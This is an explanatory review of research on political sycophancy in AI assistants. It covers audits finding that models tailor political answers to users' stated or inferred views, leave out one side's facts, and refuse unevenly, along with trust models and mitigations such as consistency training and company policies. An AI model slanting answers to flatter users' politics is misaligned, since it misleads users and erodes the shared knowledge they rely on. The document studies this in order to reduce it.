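Timoneda's users revealed their politics by giving opinions, while Törnberg and Schimmel used a single sentence to indicate the user's politics. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick on multiple-choice political questions and collected 30,990 responses. Most of the questions came from Pew surveys, so they could compare the models' answers with those of real Democrats and Republicans.

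When the models had no information about who was asking, their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 most partisan survey questions. When the question began with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", that share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, to between 14 and 43 percent. The corresponding sentence for a progressive Democrat raised the share to between 85 and 93 percent. Introducing the user as a university researcher made almost no difference, so the models were reacting to the user's stated politics and not merely to being told something about the user.

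On Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the conservative label moved answers eight times as far as the progressive one. They argue that this is because the models already sounded like Democrats, which left them little room to move further left and much more room to move right. As this explanation predicts, the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right for the Republican. But there were only six models, and each shift is measured from the model's starting position, which can itself create some correlation between the two.

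The answers models give to an unknown user may themselves be tailored. Before answering 30 of the questions, the models said which answer the user wanted to hear. With no information about the user, they named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for a self-described progressive Democrat and 19 percent for a self-described conservative Republican. In a separate test, the models usually described the unknown user as a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that audits that find a left-wing lean may partly be measuring how models respond to a presumed academic.

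The result about the university researcher fits this reading, since telling a model something it already assumes shouldn't change its answer. But a model's description of what the user wants is weak evidence of how it produced its own answer, because a model that leaned left for other reasons might present its own answer as the one the user wants.

The opening sentence is also ambiguous. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" could be a request for a conservative's view, in which case the model would be following the request by giving a conservative answer. The model can't explain how it interpreted the question in a multiple-choice test.

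*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* tests identity and opinion cues separately. Thirteen models commented on 450 short news items, each containing evidence for both a left-wing and a right-wing view. In one condition, the model received a profile of the user's political group. In another, it received a first-person argument for one side that gave no hint of who wrote it. Three language models, two of them among the thirteen, then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

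Models that responded strongly to group labels tended to respond weakly to stated opinions, and vice versa. Kimi K2.5's comments for right-wing and left-wing groups were 15.8 points apart, but when the user argued for one side, it moved toward the other. Llama 3.3's comments were 4.6 points apart for the groups and 10.3 for the arguments. Across the 13 models, the rankings for the two cues had a correlation of −0.76. Kimi would therefore have looked resistant to its users' politics in an audit that used only stated opinions, and an audit that used only labels would have missed most of Llama's mirroring. When the user supplied both cues, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two effects and close to the larger one.

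Sometimes the models followed a user's group label over the opinion the user stated. When a user from a group called Committed Conservatives argued for a left-wing policy, Kimi and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B both moved almost 7 points to the right. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges agreed less when both a label and an opinion were present. The group profiles also described their members' politics, so the models didn't have to rely on stereotypes alone.

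The judges found that comments omitted one side's facts 9 percent of the time when the model knew nothing about the user, 28 percent after the user stated an opinion, and 20 percent after the model was given a group profile. An answer tailored to a group profile can therefore shift substantially and still look fairly balanced. A user who has given no opinion also has less reason to suspect that the answer was written to please them.

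Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by giving ten models pairs of questions that differed only in their contested terms. The topics came from election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Changing the terms reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs among the seven models that anyone can download and run, and in 4.2 percent among the three closed models. Most of the closed models' reversals came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which changed sides in 20.9 percent of multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 percent.

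Building a political assumption into the question had a larger average effect (1.14 points on a five-point scale) than using contested terms (0.74). Some of that effect may come from the question's content rather than from mirroring. If a question mentions the strain that immigration puts on public services, a sensible answer will discuss public services. In the multiple-choice version, the models also responded to different statements on each side, and a model can agree without contradiction that immigration strains services and that it helps the economy grow.

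Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also attached short biographies of invented users to ordinary survey questions. The user's stated ideology had by far the largest effect on the answers. Answers to liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open models. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. An assistant that knows only that a user is 60 and left school at 16 will probably not slant its answers much, at least on these topics and in a single exchange.

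Refusals were uneven in this audit too. Gemini gave usable answers to only 59 percent of the questions that came with a biography, and it failed to answer conservatives more often than liberals. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left it out of the comparison for that reason. In Timoneda's audit, Claude took positions mainly with strong conservatives, so there is no general rule about which side gets more refusals.

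### Memory and long conversations

In most of these audits, the user reveals their politics in the same conversation as the question. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (*Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, 2025) instead used GPT-4o to test the effect of the information that ChatGPT stores about its users. They created one user with views typical of Republican voters, one with views typical of Democrats, and one about whom ChatGPT knew nothing. The two partisan users gave their views on diversity programmes, abortion, guns and vaccination, but never named a party.

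ChatGPT received these views either through its custom instructions, a box where users write what the assistant should know about them, or through its memory, which it fills automatically from earlier conversations. Repeating the statements ten times did not get them saved to memory, and ChatGPT saved the Democratic user's support for abortion rights only after eight messages of discussion.

The researchers then asked eight questions on other subjects, each in a new conversation. With both methods, the answers reflected the user's inferred politics: those for the Republican user mentioned the economy and local matters more often, and those for the Democratic user mentioned democracy and global matters more often. The answers for the unknown user were most like those for the Democrat with custom instructions, which is consistent with the left-wing starting point that Törnberg and Schimmel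 found. With three accounts and eight questions, the study can show that stored views affect answers to unrelated questions, but not how often or how strongly. Emphasizing the local economy more may also be a harmless choice of example, unless it leads the user to a different conclusion.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations from 38 American college students. Over two weeks, the students sent an average of 90 everyday questions each to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers then had several models answer new questions with and without a student's history, which they supplied either as the full conversation or as a short memory profile of the student.

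The best-known figure from this study is about personal advice, not politics. The models read accounts of conflicts from a Reddit forum, and a language model judged whether each answer found any fault with the person asking. With a memory profile, the tendency to side with the user rose by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout didn't change significantly with a profile, but its tendency to side with the user rose by 25 percent when it was given the full conversation. GPT-5.1 didn't change significantly with either.

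Better knowledge of the user can't be the whole explanation. Llama became 15 percent more agreeable, and Gemini 9 percent, when the researchers supplied an artificial conversation not taken from any real user. A long conversation can evidently make some models more agreeable even if it contains no information about the user. The reputation model doesn't predict this, since a source gains from agreeing only if it has some idea of what the user believes. A habit of agreeing learned in training seems a more natural explanation.

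Jain and colleagues found that a student's history brought explanations of political topics closer to the student's own views, but only where the model had inferred those views accurately. Students rated on a four-point scale how well the explanations reflected their views, and the difference was between a quarter and half a point. They also rated how accurately each model had inferred their views, and judged GPT-4.1 Mini somewhat accurate in 71 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45 percent.

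The extension of the reputation model predicts this, but so would almost any account of mirroring. An AI system can't move its answers towards a user's view if it has inferred that view incorrectly, whatever its reason for mirroring.

### Scripted users and real ones

Scripted users let researchers identify what caused a difference in answers. Timoneda assigned each user's politics at random and kept the rest of the script the same, so when GPT-5.5 answered liberals and conservatives differently, their politics must have been the reason. Records of real conversations can't isolate the cause this way, because real liberals and conservatives ask different questions in different words. When the supplement to *AI Pandering* applies one of the paper's tests to WildChat, a large collection of such records, a match between a user's politics and the answer could therefore come from the question.

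The scripts that make this control possible are unusually blunt. Timoneda's strong conservative calls abortion murder and then asks the assistant whether it should be legal. The audits measure how assistants respond to such users, but not how common those users are. Most of the students in the study by Jain and colleagues presumably wrote more about coursework than about elections, and after two weeks Claude could infer the politics of fewer than half of them reasonably well. For people like these, tailoring by ideology would be weaker than the scripts suggest and would more often fail to match their politics.

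Scripts could also understate the effect. The single-exchange audits give the assistant no time to adapt, and in Timoneda's audit DeepSeek and Mistral leaned further towards the user with each statement of the user's views. None of the scripted conversations lasts for months. Timoneda reached the commercial models through their APIs and ran the open ones directly. The apps that most people use may add a stored memory, which would give the assistant more information about the user, or further instructions from the company, which could limit how far it adapts.

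So far, Jain and colleagues provide the only direct evidence on this question from real users' own histories. They studied 38 students and two models that are no longer current. About half the time, the students rated a political explanation differently when it drew on their two weeks of conversation history than when it didn't.

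## What is lost when users no longer receive the same answer

A user may notice no loss from a tailored answer, and may prefer it to one that everyone receives. Any loss falls on people who have to argue, vote or organize with one another. They may no longer receive the same content or know what others have received, and outsiders may no longer be able to inspect and correct the answers.

### Content, common knowledge and correction

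Suppose a town's newspaper reports that the mayor took money from a builder whose project she later approved. Residents may disagree about whether she should resign, but they are arguing about the same report. If they each ask an assistant instead, one might read that the mayor took a bribe and another that she accepted a legal donation. They would then disagree even about what happened. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) argues that social media at least keeps people on a shared platform, while generative AI tailored to each person creates "isolated experiences that diverge from a shared public narrative". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier defended general-interest newspapers and broadcasters partly because they give a varied public some common experiences.

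Even if the assistant gives every resident the same accurate account, each of them reads it alone. A resident who would join a protest only if others came doesn't know whether her neighbours have heard the story, so she stays at home. If the story had been on the newspaper's front page, she would have known that they had heard it, and they would have known that she had too. The story would have been common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The philosopher David Lewis used this idea in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people coordinate when each person's best choice depends on what the others do.

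If a newspaper report is wrong, the mayor can read it and demand a correction, which will reach many of the same readers. Errors in an assistant's answers are harder for her to correct, because she can't read what it told a thousand residents and may get a different answer if she asks it herself. *Filter Babel* (2026) argues that the idea of disinformation presupposes a shared space where people can check claims against common evidence and contest them.

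A society can lose one of these things and keep the others. Partisan newspapers give their readers different content, but anyone can buy a copy and dispute it. AI answers can also be public. Users of the social network X can mention Grok in a conversation, and other people there can see its reply and object to it, even if the wording suits the person who asked. *Asking Grok* (2026) examines 169,137 of these exchanges.

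Public replies also have drawbacks. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) cites preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, in which Republicans on X tended to check facts with Grok rather than Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot. The same work associates the launch of the two chatbots with lower use of Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts. If the chatbots caused the decline, X weakened an existing means of public correction by adding a new one.

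An assistant can also teach people about one another. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes asking a chatbot about environmental policy while it played a typical supporter of the other party. Their estimates of that party's views became 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale, and they felt warmer towards its supporters. Democrats, who had started with larger misperceptions, improved more. Such conversations restore some of what people lose when they no longer read the same news, but they don't restore common knowledge. A Democrat who now has a better idea of what Republicans think still doesn't know what Republicans' assistants tell them, and Republicans don't know that she has learned anything.

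### How small biases divide trust

Even when accurate sources are available, people who want the truth may never find them and agree. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) shows why, using a model in which a person considers a long series of questions, such as how well masks stop a disease or how much fraud there was in an election. On each question, she reasons for herself and then sees a source's report. She never learns the right answer, so she can judge a source only by how well its reports match her own reasoning.

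Let *a* be the accuracy of her reasoning, which means its correlation with the truth. Let *b* be its bias, which means its correlation with the conservative position, so that a liberal bias is negative. The source has an accuracy α and a bias β, defined in the same way. The truth and the conservative position are unrelated on average. Over many questions, her reasoning and the source's reports will then have a correlation of

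aα + bβ.

The term aα comes from the truth that both of them partly track, and bβ comes from the bias they share. But she believes that her own reasoning is unbiased, so she attributes the whole correlation to the truth. To estimate the source's accuracy, she divides the correlation by *a*, and her trust in the source settles at

α + bβ/a.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two readers each reason with an accuracy of 0.2, but one has a bias of 0.1 to the right and the other has a bias of 0.1 to the left. Each can read either a neutral source with an accuracy of 0.6 or a partisan source with an accuracy of 0.4 and a bias of 0.6 towards the reader's own side.

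| Source | True accuracy | Trust of the right-leaning reader | Trust of the left-leaning reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Right-leaning | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Left-leaning | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Both readers trust the neutral source exactly as much as it deserves, but neither chooses it. The right-leaning reader's reasoning has a correlation of 0.14 with the right-leaning source and 0.12 with the neutral one. She takes this small gap as a sign of a large difference in quality, because she knows that she is a poor judge of these questions and that even a perfect source would have a correlation of only 0.20 with her reasoning. If each reader follows their favourite source, their beliefs have a correlation of −0.2, assuming that the sources' other errors are unrelated, whereas they would have agreed completely if both had followed the neutral source.

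Reading more widely doesn't reliably reduce disagreement. Gentzkow and colleagues consider readers who see a left-leaning, a neutral and a right-leaning source on every question, and who may overestimate their own accuracy. Each reader gives the sources whatever weights best match her own reasoning. Someone with a very slight bias would pick the neutral source if she could read only one, but with all three she combines them into a slightly slanted mixture. Seeing all three therefore increases disagreement among people with very slight biases, but reduces it among people with somewhat stronger biases, who would otherwise have read only a partisan source.

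A common source does better in an extension of the model with equal numbers of left-leaning and right-leaning readers. An outlet with no competitors chooses to be fully accurate and unbiased, because leaning either way would lose more trust on one side than it gained on the other. Everyone then hears the same report and trusts it equally, so they don't disagree. When competitors can enter cheaply, some match each camp's bias and the camps disagree. In the reputation model, a mixed audience also restrains a source, but here the restraint affects what people end up believing as well as what the source prints.

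The model depends on people being certain, or nearly certain, that their own reasoning is unbiased. Gentzkow and colleagues cite psychological research in which people underestimate their own biases. Surveys show the gap in trust that the model predicts. Ad Fontes Media (2025) reports Pew Research Center figures in which 49 percent of Democrats and 16 percent of Republicans trust the New York Times, while 3 percent of Democrats and 14 percent of Republicans trust the Daily Wire. People's preference for sources that agree with them could again explain the gap.

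### When the source adapts to the user

A newspaper doesn't know what an individual reader thinks, so when it agrees with her, that can be evidence that it is accurate. Gentzkow and colleagues assume in their model that a source and a reader agree only because both track the truth or share a bias. That assumption fails for an assistant that has inferred the user's opinion, because it can agree with her by repeating what she thinks.

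Extending the model shows how much this matters, although these figures are not in the original paper. Suppose a user's own reasoning is unbiased and has an accuracy of 0.2. If an assistant reports unbiased evidence with an accuracy of 0.6, she will correctly come to trust it at 0.6. If its answers instead give 95 percent of the weight to the evidence and 5 percent to her own view, their accuracy barely changes, at 0.61. But their correlation with her reasoning rises from 0.12 to 0.17, and her trust rises to 0.86.

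An assistant with no evidence could earn her trust in the same way. If it mixed random answers with an 11 percent weight on her own view, she would trust it at 0.6, although the accuracy of its answers would be only 0.02. She is checking the assistant against her own judgement, which is already part of its answer. A user's trust can therefore grow even though the assistant is adapting to her, as long as she treats its answers as independent of her opinion.

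If the first assistant gave a user's view a weight of 10 percent, its answers would correlate at 0.23 with her reasoning, more than even a perfect source's could. A careful user could notice this and might conclude that the assistant was copying her. But in the version of the model where people are unsure of their own accuracy, she would instead decide that she was a better judge than she had thought.

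An experiment supports the link between agreement and trust. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people interacted with assistants that took on particular opinions and personalities. People found the assistants that shared their opinions more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive. Matching their personality had little or no effect. The extended model would predict the higher trust, but the experiment doesn't show that people came to trust the assistants by checking them against their own reasoning.

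Adaptation would also make divided trust harder to see. If an assistant acted as the right-leaning source with one reader in the example and as the left-leaning source with the other, both would trust it at 0.7. A survey would show both camps trusting the same assistant, even though their beliefs were as far apart as those of people who read rival newspapers. Widespread trust in one assistant is therefore poor evidence that its users share a reference point.

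### What people shared before

Some of this loss may have happened long before AI assistants, because the press was already divided, though perhaps less than people suppose. Gallup/Knight Foundation (2021) tracked reading on an experimental news platform and found that, of every 100 articles a partisan user opened, 36 came from sympathetic sources, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from opposing ones, even when the platform showed the source. These readers were choosing from a varied selection. Flaxman, Goel and Rao found that people who go directly to a news site see very little from the other side. People seem fairly willing to read opposing sources when they are shown them, and someone who gets a private answer has fewer chances to come across them.

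A divided press also preserves some common knowledge, because someone who watches only a partisan channel knows that millions of others saw the same broadcast.

Assistants could even give people more in common than they had before. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that a small number of general-purpose systems could draw on many sources and support a shared basis for political knowledge. Such a system might keep the facts constant and vary only the framing. For example, it could tell two users how many lives a road scheme would save and how much it would cost, but put the lives first for one user and the cost first for the other. They would weigh the scheme differently but could still have a productive argument.

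There is some evidence that assistants give everyone similar answers on settled questions. Four of the six systems that Timoneda audited did so on climate change. The 21 percent figure for opposite answers came from a model without feedback, so it doesn't describe settled questions. Contested topics look less promising, because models more often leave out one side's facts once a user has stated an opinion, and people can't discuss facts they never received.

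### Summaries with less slant

AI systems also rewrite what other people have published, and can remove slant in the process. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, tested the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. They collected 13,777 political articles from five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning American outlets, and had each browser summarize every article, which produced 41,331 summaries. A language model then rated the political slant of each article and summary on a five-point scale.

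Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28 percent of left-leaning articles and 33 percent of right-leaning ones. Summaries of neutral articles were neutral 95 percent of the time. On average, the articles fully supported 83 percent of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5 percent. Most of the remaining sentences added background or used imprecise wording.

The Edge browser reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how journalists express praise and criticism rather than a bias in the browsers.

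The ratings measure a text's framing, tone and evaluative language, which is not quite the same as measuring slant. A summary that removes a justified criticism sounds more neutral but may represent the evidence less accurately. Still, the results show that AI systems don't always amplify the slant in their material. The results can't show whether the browsers tailor summaries to the reader, because Xia and colleagues started a new conversation for each article and connected through a single American address. They also didn't test how the summaries affected readers.

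### Tailored answers that correct false beliefs

The best-known evidence that personalized answers can bring people closer to the truth comes from a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. They reported that conversations with an AI model substantially reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had named themselves. The result surprised many researchers, because corrections usually have modest effects on people who firmly hold such beliefs.

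In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) repeated the experiment and looked for the cause. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A model turned the description into a single statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI that answered their particular reasons with counterevidence, and rated their confidence again.

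In the first of the two new studies, with 1,290 people across eight conditions, average belief fell by 10.9 points after the standard conversation. Belief fell about as much when the AI was told to inform people rather than persuade them, and when participants knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds. When the AI had to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points.

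The second study, with 903 people, added a control group that talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 1.4 in the control group. Of the participants who initially thought the theory more likely true than false, 23 percent ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5 percent in the control group. A single tailored message reduced belief by 11.8 points, almost as much as a conversation.

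These results count against the idea that personalization must divide people. The AI tailored only the form of its answers, choosing different evidence for each person but trying to lead all of them to the same conclusion, that the theory was false. Trust in AI helped a little but wasn't essential. When Costello and colleagues pooled the second study with the two experiments from 2024, people with fairly low trust in AI still changed their belief by 10.7 points more than the control group.

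None of the conditions gave every believer in a theory the same well-written rebuttal, so the studies don't show how much of the effect came from tailoring. The 2026 studies measured belief immediately after the conversation. They are also not an independent check, because the same researchers ran the original experiments. The AI had instructions to argue against the belief or at least to supply counterevidence. An ordinary assistant has no such instructions, and one that has learned to agree with its users might defend the theory instead.

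*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) tested a similar idea in groups. Participants rated whether a statement was true, then read comments from other participants or from a personalized bot that appeared as another player. The groups with a bot moved closer to the truth. This arrangement also keeps some of what is lost when each person gets a private answer, because people exchange their reasons with one another.

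### The missing study of a whole population

No published study seems to have measured whether the beliefs of assistant users as a whole become more or less alike over time. The closest is probably *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, which compared people who leaned in opposite directions. Its 1,510 participants each faced ten of thirty decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They said which way they leaned, then either decided at once or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes.

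The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62 percent of the considerations it raised supporting the participant's first inclination. But it also raised considerations that people had missed, and the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. With a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose to 77 percent and the gap between the two groups was about the same as without a chat. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart.

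Participants' guesses about what other people would choose also moved 0.11 standard deviations closer together. Participants may therefore have treated the chatbot's answers as information about other people as well as about the decision. This suggests that an assistant could support some shared expectations even in private conversations, at least when it gives everyone similar advice.

Most of the thirty tasks were economic decisions, and none concerned a fact on which political parties disagree. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* notes that Rathje and colleagues, who did study highly polarized political issues, found no effect of standard models on attitudes. Both experiments used brief conversations, so neither can show what happens after an assistant has spent a year learning a user's opinions.

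A study of a population would need to randomly assign people to an assistant that remembers and adapts to them, the same assistant with no information about them, or their usual news sources. It would follow them for months and ask them about factual claims, some that events soon settle and some that stay disputed. Comparing the two assistants would isolate the effect of tailoring, and comparing each with ordinary news would show whether people had lost anything they previously shared. Friends may show each other their answers, so researchers would do better to assign whole groups of friends than individuals.

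Such a study would have to measure accuracy and disagreement separately. Suppose one camp thinks a true claim is 30 percent likely and the other thinks it is 70 percent likely. If tailored answers raise these figures to 50 and 95 percent, both camps are better informed, but the gap between them has grown from 40 to 45 points. The researchers would also need to ask people what answers they think the other camp receives, and test how many errors outsiders can find in a sample of the answers. Two populations with equally accurate beliefs could still differ greatly in how well their members understood one another and how quickly they could correct a mistake.

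## Measures that could limit slant by user

An assistant gains from telling users what they already believe only if it can guess their beliefs and those users rarely see other people's answers or learn the truth. Some measures against slant change these conditions. Others leave the incentive in place and rely on training, company policy or law to stop the assistant from acting on it.

### Comparing answers across users

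Suppose one user from each camp asks an assistant about the same claim. The assistant's evidence contradicts the first user's belief and supports the second's. Both users expect honesty, and neither will ever learn the truth. In the running example, an honest assistant has a reputation of 0.165 with the first user and 0.220 with the second, for a total of 0.385. If it tells both users what they already believe, the total is 0.440.

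Let c be the chance that the two users compare their answers. A high-quality source would never give opposite answers, so the users take a mismatch as proof that the source is normal, and its reputation with both drops to zero. The expected total from tailoring is (1 − c) × 0.440. Tailoring is no longer worthwhile when this total is below 0.385, which happens once c exceeds about 13 percent. Gentzkow and Shapiro didn't analyse comparisons between users, so this threshold and the other calculations below extend their model.

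Comparing the answers given to two users penalizes the assistant for inconsistency but not for error. The assistant would also earn 0.385 by telling both users the opposite of what it found. As with a newspaper read by two equal camps, honesty is the better choice only if there is some chance that the truth will come out. Feedback about the truth also reduces the amount of comparison needed.

| Chance that the truth comes out | Chance of comparison at which tailoring stops paying |
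|---|---|
| 0% | 13% |
| 10% | 8% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 28% | None needed |

A user has to compare answers with someone who holds the opposing view, because two friends who agree will get the same tailored answer. If four-fifths of her friends share her view and she picks one at random, she would have to compare 63 percent of her answers to reach the 13 percent threshold. She could instead ask the assistant again from an account with no history, posing as someone who holds the opposing view. She would need to do this for about one answer in four, because a mismatch could affect only her own opinion of the source. Researchers who run paired-persona audits do the same thing on a larger scale, and publishing a mismatch can damage the source's reputation with people who never compared answers.

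Real mismatches are rarely so clear. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a speech that "was received well" but "included several controversial claims". Reversing the two clauses leaves a different impression without changing the facts. A user who compares two such answers can't tell whether her politics or chance decided the order. Phan and colleagues argue that this kind of bias can be detected only across many answers.

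Chance differences between answers also weaken the penalty. Suppose that even an honest assistant's answers look inconsistent in 10 percent of comparisons. Users who expect every source to be honest would then learn nothing from a mismatch, since good and normal sources would produce mismatches equally often. Users who suspect that a normal source tailors its answers 21 percent of the time would lower the source's reputation from 0.20 to about 0.08 instead of to zero.

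Auditors can separate tailoring from chance by repeating each conversation, as Timoneda did, but the size of a difference is still hard to interpret. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that how often a model changes its answers depends both on how far the user's claim moves it and on how firmly it held the original answer. A weak push can reverse an answer the model barely favored, while a strong push may leave a firm answer unchanged. Tone can matter too. *SyPS* (2026) uses eight versions of each situation that vary social cues such as the user's confidence, hedging or emotional pressure. An auditor could use similar variants to check whether liberal and conservative personas get answers that differ by more than tone alone would explain.

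### Keeping the user's identity out of the answer

A company can make it harder for its model to guess a user's views, for example by withholding stored memories when the question is political or by first rewriting the question in neutral words. If the model's guesses were right 60 percent of the time instead of 90, the pull towards the guessed camp would fall from 0.044 to 0.011.

Withholding only some cues about a user can backfire. It makes the system's guess about the user vaguer, so slant is harder for users to recognize and, without feedback, can become more frequent. This measure therefore works best alongside feedback, because a weaker pull toward slant takes less feedback to overcome.

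Telling users which view the assistant has assumed they hold would also help. If an assistant with 80 percent accuracy did this truthfully, each user would know which way its answer might lean, as a newspaper's readers do. The misreporting rate would fall from 44 percent to 12 percent, the same as for a newspaper with an 80 percent majority. OpenAI already applies this approach to some personal advice. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that compares job offers may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them.

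Which cues are worth withholding depends on the model. Some models in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* reacted mainly to stated opinions, so removing a user's profile would do little for them. Giving the assistant a political persona isn't a good substitute for withholding cues. In the same study, left-wing, centrist and right-wing personas changed the starting political positions of five models but had limited effect on how far users moved them.

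Developers can also use consistency training, which trains a model to answer the same way whether or not a prompt contains an irrelevant cue, such as a leading question. Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two methods on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. One trains the model to give the same answer with the cue as it gave without it. The other trains the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, to stay the same when the cue is added. The two methods reduced sycophancy equally well. Because the model supplies its own target answers, developers don't have to rely on a fixed set of examples that may go out of date.

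*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) tests a related method on the small model Qwen3-8B. A "teacher" sees a multiple-choice question, while a "student" sees the same question with a remark from the user in favour of a wrong answer. The student is trained to answer as if the remark weren't there, and according to the paper's title, the model loses little of its general ability. Because a multiple-choice question has a known answer, the developers can be sure that the remark is misleading, which they can't be in most political conversations.

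Phan and colleagues trained a model directly on political questions. They paired subjects from opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. One language-model judge rewarded balanced framing, and another rewarded direct, substantive help. Rewarding only balance would teach the model to hedge everything, while with only the reward for help it would learn to argue uncritically for whatever a prompt asked. After training on about 500 prompts of each kind, Qwen3-14B's score for balanced framing rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent, and its helpfulness score from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the commercial models they tested, scored 47.4 percent for balanced framing and 87.6 percent for helpfulness.

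This training pairs topics rather than users, so the resulting model might criticize socialism and capitalism equally for a stranger but go easier on socialism for a known socialist. Törnberg and colleagues found that pooling feedback made separately trained models more alike, but they didn't test tailoring within one model. A direct test would give a model the same question with opposite user profiles and reward it for reaching the same conclusion. It would also need a different standard of balance. Phan and colleagues gave the highest reward to answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, but on a factual question where the evidence favours one side, a midway answer is slanted.

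Consistency training can also teach a model to ignore information it should use. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states this problem in its title. For example, a model trained to disregard users' claims might discount what a long-time resident knows about local flooding.

A model trained to be consistent can learn to give everyone the same bad answer. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more self-consistent, cites work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training increased sycophancy in models built for controlled experiments. Even if this training removes the slant, it doesn't change the company's incentive, so later training on users' ratings could bring the slant back.

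### Company policies and laws

When Timoneda checked in July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stated in its main public document on political answers how a system should treat a user whose politics it has inferred. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* told models not to have an agenda and said no topic was off limits. Anthropic's evaluation of even-handedness, published in November 2025, gives a model paired prompts that request opposing positions, then scores how evenly it treats them and how often it refuses. Each test is a single exchange, and the evaluation varies the request but not the user. A model could therefore score very well and still tailor its answers to users it has information about.

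OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) had already set out a principle that could apply to such users. It says that a model may adapt its tone and style to hints from the user, but that only an explicit instruction can override defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity, which "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

OpenAI revised the *Model Spec* on October 29, 2026. Infobae reports that users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not infer this preference just from what it thinks the person wants to hear. In one example described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have called themselves committed Democrats should get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view.

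That example involves a stated identity. The new version seems to cover inferred identity too, at least for the position an answer takes. A system that guessed a user's politics from her vocabulary and slanted its answer to match would be making the kind of inference the rule forbids. It is less clear whether the rule would stop a system from answering users on one side and refusing those on the other, as Claude tended to do on abortion in Timoneda's audit.

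thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in difficult cases. The Supreme Court example is open to this criticism. A harder one would be a user who has never mentioned a party, has complained about gun laws in several earlier conversations, and now asks whether background checks reduce crime.

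A model may also fail to follow its developer's policy. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models don't yet fully reflect its revised guidelines. OpenAI has also promised never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that accompany a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in ChatGPT. This promise covers deliberate slant through system messages, but training can still accidentally teach a model to slant its answers.

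Written rules are more useful when outsiders can test whether a company follows them. A company that has promised not to tailor its conclusions has more to lose from published evidence of tailoring than one that has made no such promise. In the running example, an expected penalty above 0.055 per slanted answer would end the slant, as would a professional norm of the same strength.

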